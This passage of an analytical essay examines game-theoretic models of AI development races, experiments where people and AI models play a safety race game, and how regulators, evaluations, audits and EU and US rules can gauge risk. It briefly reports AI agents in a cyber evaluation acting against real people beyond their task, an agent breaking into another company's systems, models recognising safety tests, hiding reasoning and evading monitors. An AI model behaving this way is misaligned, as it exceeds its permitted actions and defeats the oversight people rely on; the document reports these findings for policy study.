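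More competitors do not increase the danger in every model with a shared disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. A second competitor creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the later model, so the contrast comes from the models' different assumptions about the race rather than a dispute between rival schools.

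Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes furthest in denying that danger deters. Suppose that the first firm to launch a successful system gains 100 and the second gets nothing. Any launch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the structure is Tan's. Launching first is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

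and letting the rival launch first is worth −200. Each firm tries to launch first, although both would be better off at zero if nobody launched. If the catastrophe cost 10,000 instead, the two figures would be −1,920 and −2,000. The advantage of going first would still be 80, because the expected cost of the catastrophe is the same either way and cancels out.

Tan calls the conditions under which firms launch despite an expected loss the "suicide region". The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because more launches then carry an expected loss, but the larger loss deters none of them. In the 2020 model's terms, this is a dilemma zone with no upper boundary.

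The cancellation holds only if the danger is the same whoever launches, but a firm can often affect that danger. In the first example, if a rival under no pressure would take longer and launch with only a 10% chance of catastrophe, letting it go first would be worth −100. That is better than −120, so the firm would wait. The size of the catastrophe matters whenever a firm's own haste makes a catastrophe more likely.

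Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) with the opposite result, in which two players can settle into stable cooperation once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because their players decide whether to race at all, while Tan's are already racing. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also in the middle of a race, and high risk still makes them slow down. Unlike Tan's firms, they can respond to each other. In Tan's model the first successful launch decides the outcome, so there is no later stage in which the loser could retaliate or the winner could regret having started a race.

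| Model | Who suffers in a disaster | Can firms respond to each other? | Does high risk make firms careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, short races | The firm that cut corners | Too late to matter | Yes |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both firms | Yes | Yes, unless capabilities are already far ahead of safety |
| Gan | All laboratories | No | Only if delay removes a lot of danger |
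| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms | No, each chooses once | Not enough to stop a crowded race |
| Tan | Both firms | No, the first success ends the race | No |

A firm voluntarily becomes careful when its own restraint makes it safer. In the 2020 model, restraint removes the whole risk to the firm. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down removes only the danger it creates, so it needs a large benefit from each month of delay. In Tan's model, restraint removes none of the danger because the rival launches anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with its rival cannot reduce the danger alone, but by holding back it can get the rival to hold back too.

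This makes the upper boundary of the dilemma zone less reliable than the lower one. In almost any model where progress has value, there is a level of danger below which the firms would jointly prefer to hurry. Whether there is also a level above which they would act safely without regulation depends on the kind of accident. A faulty product that ruins its maker's reputation resembles the setbacks of the 2020 model, and firms may guard against it without regulation. The same firms could still be reckless about a loss of control that harmed everyone, which would be closer to Tan's catastrophe, especially if firms could hide their progress until it was too late to respond.

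## Do people and AI models race as the theory predicts?

So far, people and AI models mostly have not raced as the theory predicts. It predicts that nearly everyone will switch from UNSAFE to SAFE as the risk of a setback rises from 60% to 90%. When Fernández Domingos and Han had people play the race for money, the players chose UNSAFE almost equally often at both levels. AI models playing the same game ranged from mostly choosing SAFE to mostly choosing UNSAFE, and some hardly responded to the risk.

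### How the experiment worked

In a study released in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them one and a half. Both players then saw each other's choice and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won £2, and if they tied, each won £1. Players also earned between about 1p and 5p a round.

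The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

At a speed advantage of 1.5, these maximums fall in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones of the 2020 model. The two higher levels were probably chosen for this reason, since Han and colleagues had used 60% and 90% to illustrate the dilemma and compliance zones. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* also lists validating theoretical predictions among the purposes of the project behind the experiment. But Fernández Domingos and Han call the two levels low and high risk, and do not present them as a test of the zones. They added the 10% level later, because people had not behaved as the original model predicted and a revised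 model suggested that a lower risk would produce a clearer difference.

The zones' boundaries are also lower in the experiment. The innovation zone ends at a risk of 13% instead of 33%, and applying the risk-dominance test to the experiment's payoffs gives the dilemma zone an upper boundary of about 66% instead of 78%.

| Maximum risk | Both SAFE | Both UNSAFE | UNSAFE player with a SAFE rival | SAFE player with an UNSAFE rival | Zone |
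|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.18 | 1.22 | 2.19 | 0.11 | Innovation |
| 60% | 1.18 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.11 | Dilemma |
| 90% | 1.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.11 | Compliance |

*Expected earnings in pounds for players who make the same choice in every round, calculated from the experiment's payoffs.*

Each level therefore stays in the same zone, although 10% and 60% are now close to a boundary.

Another difference matters more at high risk. In the 2020 model, any UNSAFE firm can have a setback, but in the experiment only a winner or a tied player can. Someone who was bound to lose could therefore choose UNSAFE in every round without risking a setback, and against an UNSAFE rival this paid 4p a round instead of 1.2p. So even at 90% risk, it made sense to copy a rival who was ahead and kept choosing UNSAFE. This makes the experiment a somewhat unfair test of the compliance zone.

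### Did people respond to the risk?

In May 2024, before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected people to choose SAFE more often at 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general attitude to risk to influence their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

From the second round on, people chose UNSAFE 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. The evolutionary model of the same game predicts 98.0% and 1.9%, respectively, if players strongly favour the choice with the highest payoff.

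The null result does not rule out a modest response to risk, but the experiment is very unlikely to have missed a fall from 98% to 2%. Given the spread of individual choices, a true difference of more than about 10 percentage points is unlikely, even after allowing for the influence that paired players had on each other.

To measure attitudes to risk, Fernández Domingos and Han had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race. The safest paid a guaranteed 56p and the riskiest was a coin toss between 4p and £1.40. The choice of gamble did not predict how often someone chose UNSAFE. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the two.

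People did choose UNSAFE more often at the 10% level, 64.0% of the time. This comparison was exploratory, because the 10% level was not part of the registered plan. The difference from both higher levels is significant in simple tests, but these treat paired players as independent. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the players at the 10% level, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In a regression that accounts for the pairing and for players' nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences are no longer significant. It is therefore uncertain whether people responded even to a sixfold increase in risk.

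### What went with UNSAFE choices?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They had not registered these analyses in advance, which raises the chance that some of the patterns are flukes.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of UNSAFE, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose UNSAFE in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
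| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| Player chose UNSAFE in the first round | 0.217 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 55% |
| Maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 | Above 0.1 | 45% |

*From the fullest regression. The first two rows apply to players who chose SAFE in the previous round, and the second only if their rival did too. The last column is calculated from the coefficients.*

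The rival's last move is the best-supported influence, since it is significant in every version of this regression that includes it. However, the registered method, which lets each pair have its own overall tendency towards UNSAFE, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. But copying could also raise a pair's overall tendency towards UNSAFE, so the registered method may understate copying.

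The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* suggests. The effect in the table applies only when both players have just chosen SAFE. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE again. When the regression estimates a single effect of position across all situations, being behind is not associated with more UNSAFE choices. The finding also depends on including the player's first choice in the regression. Without it, the p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.113. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows what caused a choice.

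If people do copy their rivals, they are playing something like tit-for-tat. That strategy makes little difference to short races in the 2020 model, but it could do harm among real players, because one reckless choice would provoke another.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Most are small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although the paper's title calls them "frontier" models. Pham and colleagues give a full breakdown by risk for five of the seven.

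| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

*Share of choices that were UNSAFE. The figures for people leave out the first round.*

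The Gemini models gradually became more careful as the risk rose, but they still chose UNSAFE more than half the time when it was 90%. The two OpenAI models barely responded to the risk. GPT-5.4-nano's averages are close to the human ones, but they overstate the resemblance because people varied much more than most of the models did. Some people hardly ever chose UNSAFE and others nearly always did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play.

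Claude Opus 5 did switch abruptly from UNSAFE to SAFE, but at a lower risk than the theory predicts. It chose UNSAFE almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Overall, it chose UNSAFE 33% of the time, which implies that it also chose SAFE nearly every time at 60%, in the middle of the original dilemma zone. This may be because it was playing against a copy of itself. If both players always make the same choice, SAFE gives them a higher payoff than UNSAFE at any risk above 13%. Nobody has shown that the model reasoned this way, and the result might not hold against a different model.

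The wording of the prompt often affected the models more than the risk in the game did. In some races, Pham and colleagues described the executive in charge of the company as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the UNSAFE rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks, when measured, had made no difference to how they played, but a description in a prompt works more like an order than a personality trait.

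It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Larger models may do much better, but without the same test, their SAFE choices could reflect the appeal of the word "safe" as much as any weighing of the odds. People saw the same labels, so the word could have influenced them too.

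Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in races with more than two companies.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

*Share of choices that were UNSAFE, averaged over the three risk levels.*

In theory, more competitors should widen the dilemma zone. GPT-5.4-nano chose UNSAFE about 55% of the time in two-company races and 84% of the time with three companies, which seems consistent with this. But the model may have been responding to poorer returns from SAFE rather than to the number of rivals. Pham and colleagues did not run a matched two-company condition, and adding companies also changed the payoffs because all the companies shared a fixed income. When every company chose SAFE, each earned 1 unit a round with two companies, earned nothing with four, and lost 0.2 with five.

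### How sharp is the upper boundary?

These experiments are mainly relevant to the upper boundary of the dilemma zone, because only that boundary is a prediction about behaviour. People's behaviour showed no sign of this boundary between 60% and 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce the human averages with an evolutionary model only by making imitation very noisy. In their best fit, the intensity of selection is 0.01. At a risk of 90%, a player earning 24p by being UNSAFE would then copy a SAFE player earning £1.18 only about 61% of the time. With that much noise, the change from UNSAFE to SAFE as risk rises is gradual rather than abrupt.

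Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because it should push the share of UNSAFE choices towards half but not beyond. The proof by Antal and colleagues implies that if players are either always SAFE or always UNSAFE, the SAFE ones should be more common when the risk is above 66%, however noisy the imitation. Yet at a risk of 90%, people still chose UNSAFE more than half the time. The rule that spared losers from setbacks may explain some of this. Strategies that copy the rival's last move, which the proof does not cover, may also contribute.

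A stronger defence of the theory is that it describes behaviour after many rounds of imitation, whereas each participant ran one race against one rival. Participants had no chance to see careless players lose their winnings and then be more careful in the next race. An experiment with repeated races might find a much sharper boundary. But the makers of the most advanced AI may not get many races to learn from either, so the behaviour of first-time players could be a better guide to theirs.

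A setback also cost participants at most a few pounds, which they had only just won, whereas a company could lose its whole business. Companies have lawyers, insurers and boards who may object to a gamble that an individual would take for fun, although they also have investors pressing for speed. Setbacks in the experiment hurt nobody else, and people willing to gamble with their own £2 might hesitate if a stranger could be injured. Most of these differences suggest that real firms would be more careful at high risk than the participants were, but nobody knows by how much.

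If firms did behave like the participants, the advice to leave the compliance zone unregulated would be costly. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who each choose UNSAFE 56% of the time would earn an average of 70p each, by a rough calculation from the experiment's payoffs. A rule that held both to SAFE would raise that to £1.18.

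## Can a regulator tell which zone a race is in?

A regulator cannot identify the zone just by watching the race, because firms skip precautions in both the innovation zone and the dilemma zone. A safety rule would hurt the firms in the innovation zone but help them in the dilemma zone.

Careful behaviour is ambiguous too. Firms may take precautions because they are in the compliance zone, because they all started out careful in the upper part of the dilemma zone, or because a rule makes them. If a rule works perfectly, no firm in the model has a setback, whether or not the rule was needed. In *Both eyes open*, a study of private AI regulators based on the race model, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) accept that a government would struggle to know whether a market is in the dilemma zone.

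If a regulator sees firms skipping precautions, the race is less likely to be in the compliance zone, where a safety rule does no harm anyway. The regulator then mainly needs to know whether the race is above the lower boundary. In a short race, that depends on the setback risk, the speed advantage and the harm to outsiders relative to the total social prize. The number of rivals and the size of the firms' prize mostly affect how tempted firms are to race, which the regulator can already see. The firms' prize also matters for judging whether a race is in the early regime, where this boundary applies.

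### Who has the information?

| Quantity | Who knows most | Reasons to misstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Setback risk | Developers, from internal tests and near misses | Understating it may prevent a rule, and overstating it may burden smaller rivals |
| Speed advantage | Developers, from their own schedules | Exaggerating the delay makes precautions look too expensive |
| Number of rivals | Partly public, except for secret projects | Exaggerating the competition makes slowing down look futile |
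| Prize | Nobody, though developers and investors have forecasts | A large forecast attracts investment |
| Outside harm | Customers, insurers, hospitals and security agencies each know a part | Developers have little reason to measure harm they do not pay for |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal evaluations, but policymakers often don't. The gap is wider for AI systems that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

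If only developers' earnings count, the firms as a group want a safety rule exactly when the regulator should impose one, so they have no reason to mislead it. Their interests diverge once setbacks harm outsiders. If each setback in the $120 million race does $80 million of public damage, a rule is worthwhile above a risk of 14%, but the firms benefit only above 33%. Between those levels, they would gain by persuading the regulator that the risk is lower than it is.

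Some firms may have the opposite motive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. An established company that can easily afford safety tests might exaggerate the danger to keep out rivals that can't.

Overstating the speed advantage can change the advice, because a larger advantage raises the disaster risk at which the dilemma zone begins. Bova and colleagues give an illustration from 2023 in which large language models have a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4. They conclude that regulation would mostly be over-regulation, because with that speed advantage the dilemma zone begins at a risk of 75%. With a speed advantage of 1.5, a 50% risk would be well inside the dilemma zone.

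Even a guess that looks neutral can favour one zone over another. To evaluate policies under uncertainty, Bova and colleagues gave equal weight to every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk from 0% to 100%. By the formulas for the zones' boundaries, 60% of those combinations fall in the innovation zone and 27% in the dilemma zone. If the speed advantage ranged only from 1 to 2, 31% would fall in the innovation zone and 46% in the dilemma zone.

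### How much do mistakes cost?

The following calculation uses the preprint's payoffs for a short race but leaves out ordinary income and the cost of precautions. The calculation itself is not in the preprint. The speed advantage is 1.5, and the regulator thinks setback risks of 10% and 60% are equally likely. Payoffs are for each firm, in multiples of B/W, the prize per round in a SAFE race.

| Policy | Risk is 10% | Risk is 60% | Average |
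|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No rule | 0.675 | 0.3 | 0.4875 |
| Learn the risk, then decide | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.5875 |

Imposing a needless rule causes a loss of 0.175, while failing to impose a needed one causes a loss of 0.2. The rule is therefore slightly better on average, and it stays better as long as there is more than a 47% chance that the risk is 60%.

Finding out the risk is worth much more than choosing well without knowing it. It adds 0.0875 to the average payoff of a safety rule, which is seven times the difference between having a rule and not having one when the risk is unknown. In the $120 million race, finding out the risk is worth $3.5 million a year for each firm, while choosing well without knowing it is worth $0.5 million.

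Harm to outsiders makes failing to impose a needed rule much worse than imposing a needless one. If each setback does $80 million of damage to the public, and each firm's payoff includes the harm it causes, the payoff without a rule is 0.575 at a risk of 10% and −0.3 at a risk of 60%. A needless rule then lowers the payoff by only 0.075, while a missing one lowers it by 0.8. The rule is worthwhile if there is more than about a 9% chance that the risk is 60%. Information is also less valuable, adding 0.0375, because the rule is worth adopting even without it.

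### Learning by waiting or by racing

These figures rest on the assumption that the regulator's choice is final, but a regulator can change course as evidence arrives. Permissionless innovation and precaution are both partly views about how society learns. Supporters of permissionless innovation think people should be free to try new technologies unless someone shows that they do serious harm. Supporters of precaution think developers should first have to show that a dangerous technology is safe enough.

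The best argument for permissionless innovation is that racing reveals how risky the technology is, so it doesn't depend on assuming the technology is safe. Suppose the regulator lets the firms race for one period, discovers the risk and then imposes a rule only if the risk is 60%. Ignoring effects on outsiders, this loses 0.0125 in the first period compared with a permanent rule, but gains 0.0875 in every later one. A permanent rule might prevent this discovery, because careful firms have no setbacks to learn from. The public would also notice an accident much more readily than a useful product that arrived a year late, so a needless rule could last for a long time.

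Regulators may also struggle to keep up with the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the argument that detailed rules require detailed knowledge of an industry, which quickly goes out of date as the industry changes. It also cites a report of a severe shortage of AI experts in the US government, and the economist George Stigler's work on why industries influence their regulators. Companies with a lot at stake get involved in regulation, while members of the public, who each bear a small part of the cost, mostly don't.

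The best argument for precaution is that some mistakes are irreversible. A trial period that could permanently destroy the market, leaving the firms with nothing, would beat a permanent rule in the long run only if the chance of destruction were below about 15%. Counting harm to the public would lower that limit. A trial is also of little use if, as Collingridge feared, the firms become too powerful to regulate by the time it ends. The regulator would then know the risk but be unable to act on it, so the average payoff would stay at 0.4875.

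A clean safety record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a regulator starts out thinking that a fast project is equally likely to have a 10% or a 60% risk of a setback, three projects without one reduce the probability of the higher risk to 8%. But if the choice is between a 0.1% and a 1% risk of catastrophe, the regulator would need about 270 projects without a catastrophe to be as confident that the lower figure is right. A handful of frontier laboratories may never run that many comparable projects.

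If careful testing revealed the risk as quickly as racing did, a regulator could take precautions and still learn how large the risk is. It could impose a rule for one period and lift it if the risk proved low. The payoff would be 0.5 in the first period and 0.5875 from then on. This is better than racing first, and it avoids the danger. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well tests can reveal risks before a product is in use.

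### What do capability evaluations measure?

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled such tests by placing an AI system's danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assuming that different tests detect different levels. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Because the model has no false alarms, the estimate can be too low but never too high.

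If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per level, the chance of missing a system that has gone x levels past a threshold is

e^(−kx)

In the main example, the threshold is level 5. The results imply a k of 2 for strong tests, 0.5 for weak tests and 0.1 for sparse tests.

| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Close to 0% | 0.5 |
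| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, sparse above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, sparse above | 40% | 1.27 |

*Delays are in time steps, each of which raises the danger by one level. The numbers are illustrative.*

Weak tests still work fairly well if evaluators apply them at every level, because the next test may catch a system that one test misses. Results are worst when there are too few tests for the most dangerous systems. If officials set the threshold where tests are sparse, the chance of missing a system that crosses it exceeds 80%, however good the tests are at lower levels.

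The acceptable miss rate depends on the harm to outsiders. Suppose the regulator in the earlier calculation imposes a rule only when a test detects that the risk is 60%, and the test misses 40% of such cases. If only the firms' earnings count, this policy yields 0.5475 on average, which is better than the 0.5 from a permanent rule. If each setback also causes $80 million of public damage, the average falls to 0.3775. Even a test that missed only 10% of such cases would then do very slightly worse than a permanent rule.

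Capability evaluations also do not measure the setback risk directly. They can show that a model is able to hack into a company, which is some evidence of how much harm an accident or misuse could do. They do not show how much skipping a particular precaution raises the chance of a setback, or how much time it saves the developer. To estimate both, a regulator would have to compare similar projects done with and without the precaution.

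Competition can make the measurements worse. Bova and colleagues expect developers in a race to spend their resources on deployment instead of tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Under a tight deadline, a developer may also dismiss a warning as a false positive and then look for evidence to justify the dismissal. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers said developers were giving them far less time to study models before release.

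Testing before release may also be too late. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging during development. The institute saw this in one of its own cyber evaluations, when AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding real-time monitoring, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

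### When models recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model can recognise it, because the model might then give the answers that evaluators want instead of behaving as it would with ordinary users. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Evaluators can look for other signs, such as the reasoning a model writes down while it works. But these signs are weakening too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told recent models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Other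 methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

The institute had expected some deterioration. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 interviews with experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted to preserve them. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties they tracked had weakened faster than they expected.

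In the 2024 testing model, this corresponds to a detection rate that falls as danger rises. The estimates could look accurate for years and then become badly wrong for the most capable systems. Forcing companies to share their test results would not fix this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the usual remedies for unequal information lose most of their effectiveness once a system can game evaluations and hide its capabilities, because the developer may be misinformed too.

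### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports come closer to measuring setback risk because they record actual failures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Large frontier developers must also submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

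A regulator can't calculate risk from a count of incidents alone. Ten incidents would be alarming if they came from 20 projects that skipped precautions and reassuring if they came from 2,000, so the regulator also needs to know how many such projects had no incidents. The number of reported incidents may also rise only because companies have become better at noticing or reporting them. Laws that require reports of serious harm will not capture most near misses, which are more common and would allow a regulator to estimate the risk sooner.

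Whistleblowers can provide some of the information that incident reports leave out. An employee may know that managers skipped a test, why they did so and how many weeks it saved. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on any investigation. But its whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could exclude an engineer who finds a problem by chance. Whistleblowers' reports are also a poor guide to how common a practice is, since people who see nothing wrong have no reason to come forward.

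### How should auditors be paid?

A regulator could also hire outsiders to look for unsafe work, but they need an incentive to look hard. *Both eyes open* examines a proposal for regulatory markets, in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must use licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. In the main example, a diligent private regulator spends 1 unit more than a lax one and catches an UNSAFE firm 60% of the time, while a lax one never does. Firms can see which kind they face before they choose how to behave.

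Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for catching UNSAFE firms, and firms take precautions only when a diligent regulator is watching. The diligent regulator then catches no one, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit, while a lax regulator breaks even. Private regulators therefore become lax, and firms go back to skipping precautions.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every private regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if the regulator fails to catch an UNSAFE firm. When firms behave only under scrutiny, a diligent regulator keeps the payment, for a net gain of 0.2, while a lax one must return it. Unlike a bounty, this scheme rewards a regulator that deters unsafe behaviour and so has nobody to catch.

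This arrangement partly avoids the need to identify the zone. When the risk is low and the speed advantage is large, firms skip precautions even under a diligent regulator. The regulator then keeps its payment only if it catches both firms, which happens 36% of the time. Its average payment is therefore 0.43, less than the 1 unit that diligence costs, so most private regulators stop investing in diligence in races where they cannot deter anyone. In the simulations, a government regulator with the same detection rate deterred all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also kept punishing firms for useful speed in the innovation zone.

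The arrangement works this well only at the right detection rate. In the simulations, a rate of about 60% makes firms careful at roughly the level of risk where it is better for all of them to be careful, while a much higher rate also deters useful speed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance what rate private regulators would achieve. The government needs to know less about the setback risk under this arrangement, but it must still discover the unsafe work that private regulators miss, or it cannot take back their payments.

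Harm to outsiders does not affect what firms or private regulators earn in this model, so a market like this could fail to stop a race that benefits the firms but hurts the public. Bova and colleagues found that once the harm to outsiders was large enough, over-regulation was no longer an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates were justified.

Whoever hires the auditor can influence the result. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit, so that auditors do not compete to please the companies they inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that if standards are too flexible, companies can shop around for a favourable opinion and auditors can cut corners. It proposes an oversight body that could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. It also suggests checking whether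 different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which would expose careless work but not a mistake they all share.

### What can officials see?

European officials have the broader legal powers. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance when that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Before requesting access to the model, the office can ask the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

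The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request as much access to a model's weights, source code and infrastructure as the provider's own employees have. Officials can also require the provider to switch off any logging of their activity, which should make it harder for the provider to tailor its answers to the evaluation. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement.

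These powers took effect only in August 2026. In the preceding months, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. After an AI agent broke into another company's systems, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." Commission officials, however, told Foo (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before making them public. Even by that account, the officials relied on what the companies chose to tell them.

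By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*). Staffing may limit how much the Commission can do with the answers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) later reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers.

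The EU's powers are better suited to checking whether a company follows the rules than to finding out whether the rules do more good than harm. Officials with full access to a model could learn a lot about its capabilities and safeguards. To estimate how much time a company would save by skipping precautions, they would also need records of how long each precaution took and whether it delayed the release.

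The US framework is narrower. An executive order signed in June 2026 directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify as "covered frontier models", as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long, CIO Dive reported.

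This process could reveal one important kind of outside harm, but the order does not direct officials to measure other dangers or how long precautions take. Independent researchers cannot check the results because they are classified. Developers may also learn little about how the government evaluated their models, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Developers who expect their models to look dangerous have the most reason to stay away, so the models officials see may be safer than average. This would matter less if nearly every leading developer took part, because officials could treat a refusal as a warning sign.

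## Are AI companies in the dilemma zone now?

The companies that train the most advanced AI models are probably in the dilemma zone, at least if we count harm to outsiders. No usable public figures exist for a frontier laboratory's setback risk or speed advantage, so the case depends partly on rough proxies and partly on what the companies say and do.

### How much time do precautions cost?

The best public figures on speed come from delays that companies have announced or proposed. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build better ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei recommended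 a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Delaying one step by six weeks delays the whole race by much less, because other research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much such a delay would postpone dangerous or fully self-improving AI.

| Precaution | Median delay | Speed advantage from skipping it | Lower boundary |
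|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks later | 2–3 days | 1.01 | 0.7% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | 1.04 | 4% |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 1.17 | 14% |

*The delays are Lifland's. The last two columns are calculated from them, on the assumption that the AI would otherwise arrive in a year.*

With the longest wait, the dilemma zone for two firms would cover setback risks from 14% to 71%. The zone starts at a low risk because the precaution takes little time. But the model assumes that SAFE development removes all the risk, and nobody expects a short wait to do that.

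The main disagreement is over how much time adequate care would take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. If careful development took five years and careless development took one, the speed advantage would be 5 and the innovation zone would extend to a risk of 80%. So the longer careful development takes, the weaker the model's case for requiring it. This odd result arises because the model treats a prize won five times sooner as five times as valuable and leaves out everyone except the firms.

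Firms can also save time by shortening tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers of OpenAI's models were getting days to test them before a release instead of months, but one cannot tell from this how much sooner the models came out. Other precautions mostly cost money. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its training runs uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, tbreak reported. In the race model, this is part of the cost of precautions, which hardly matters in a short race. But monitoring would also slow down a laboratory that could not buy more computing power.

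### How large is the risk?

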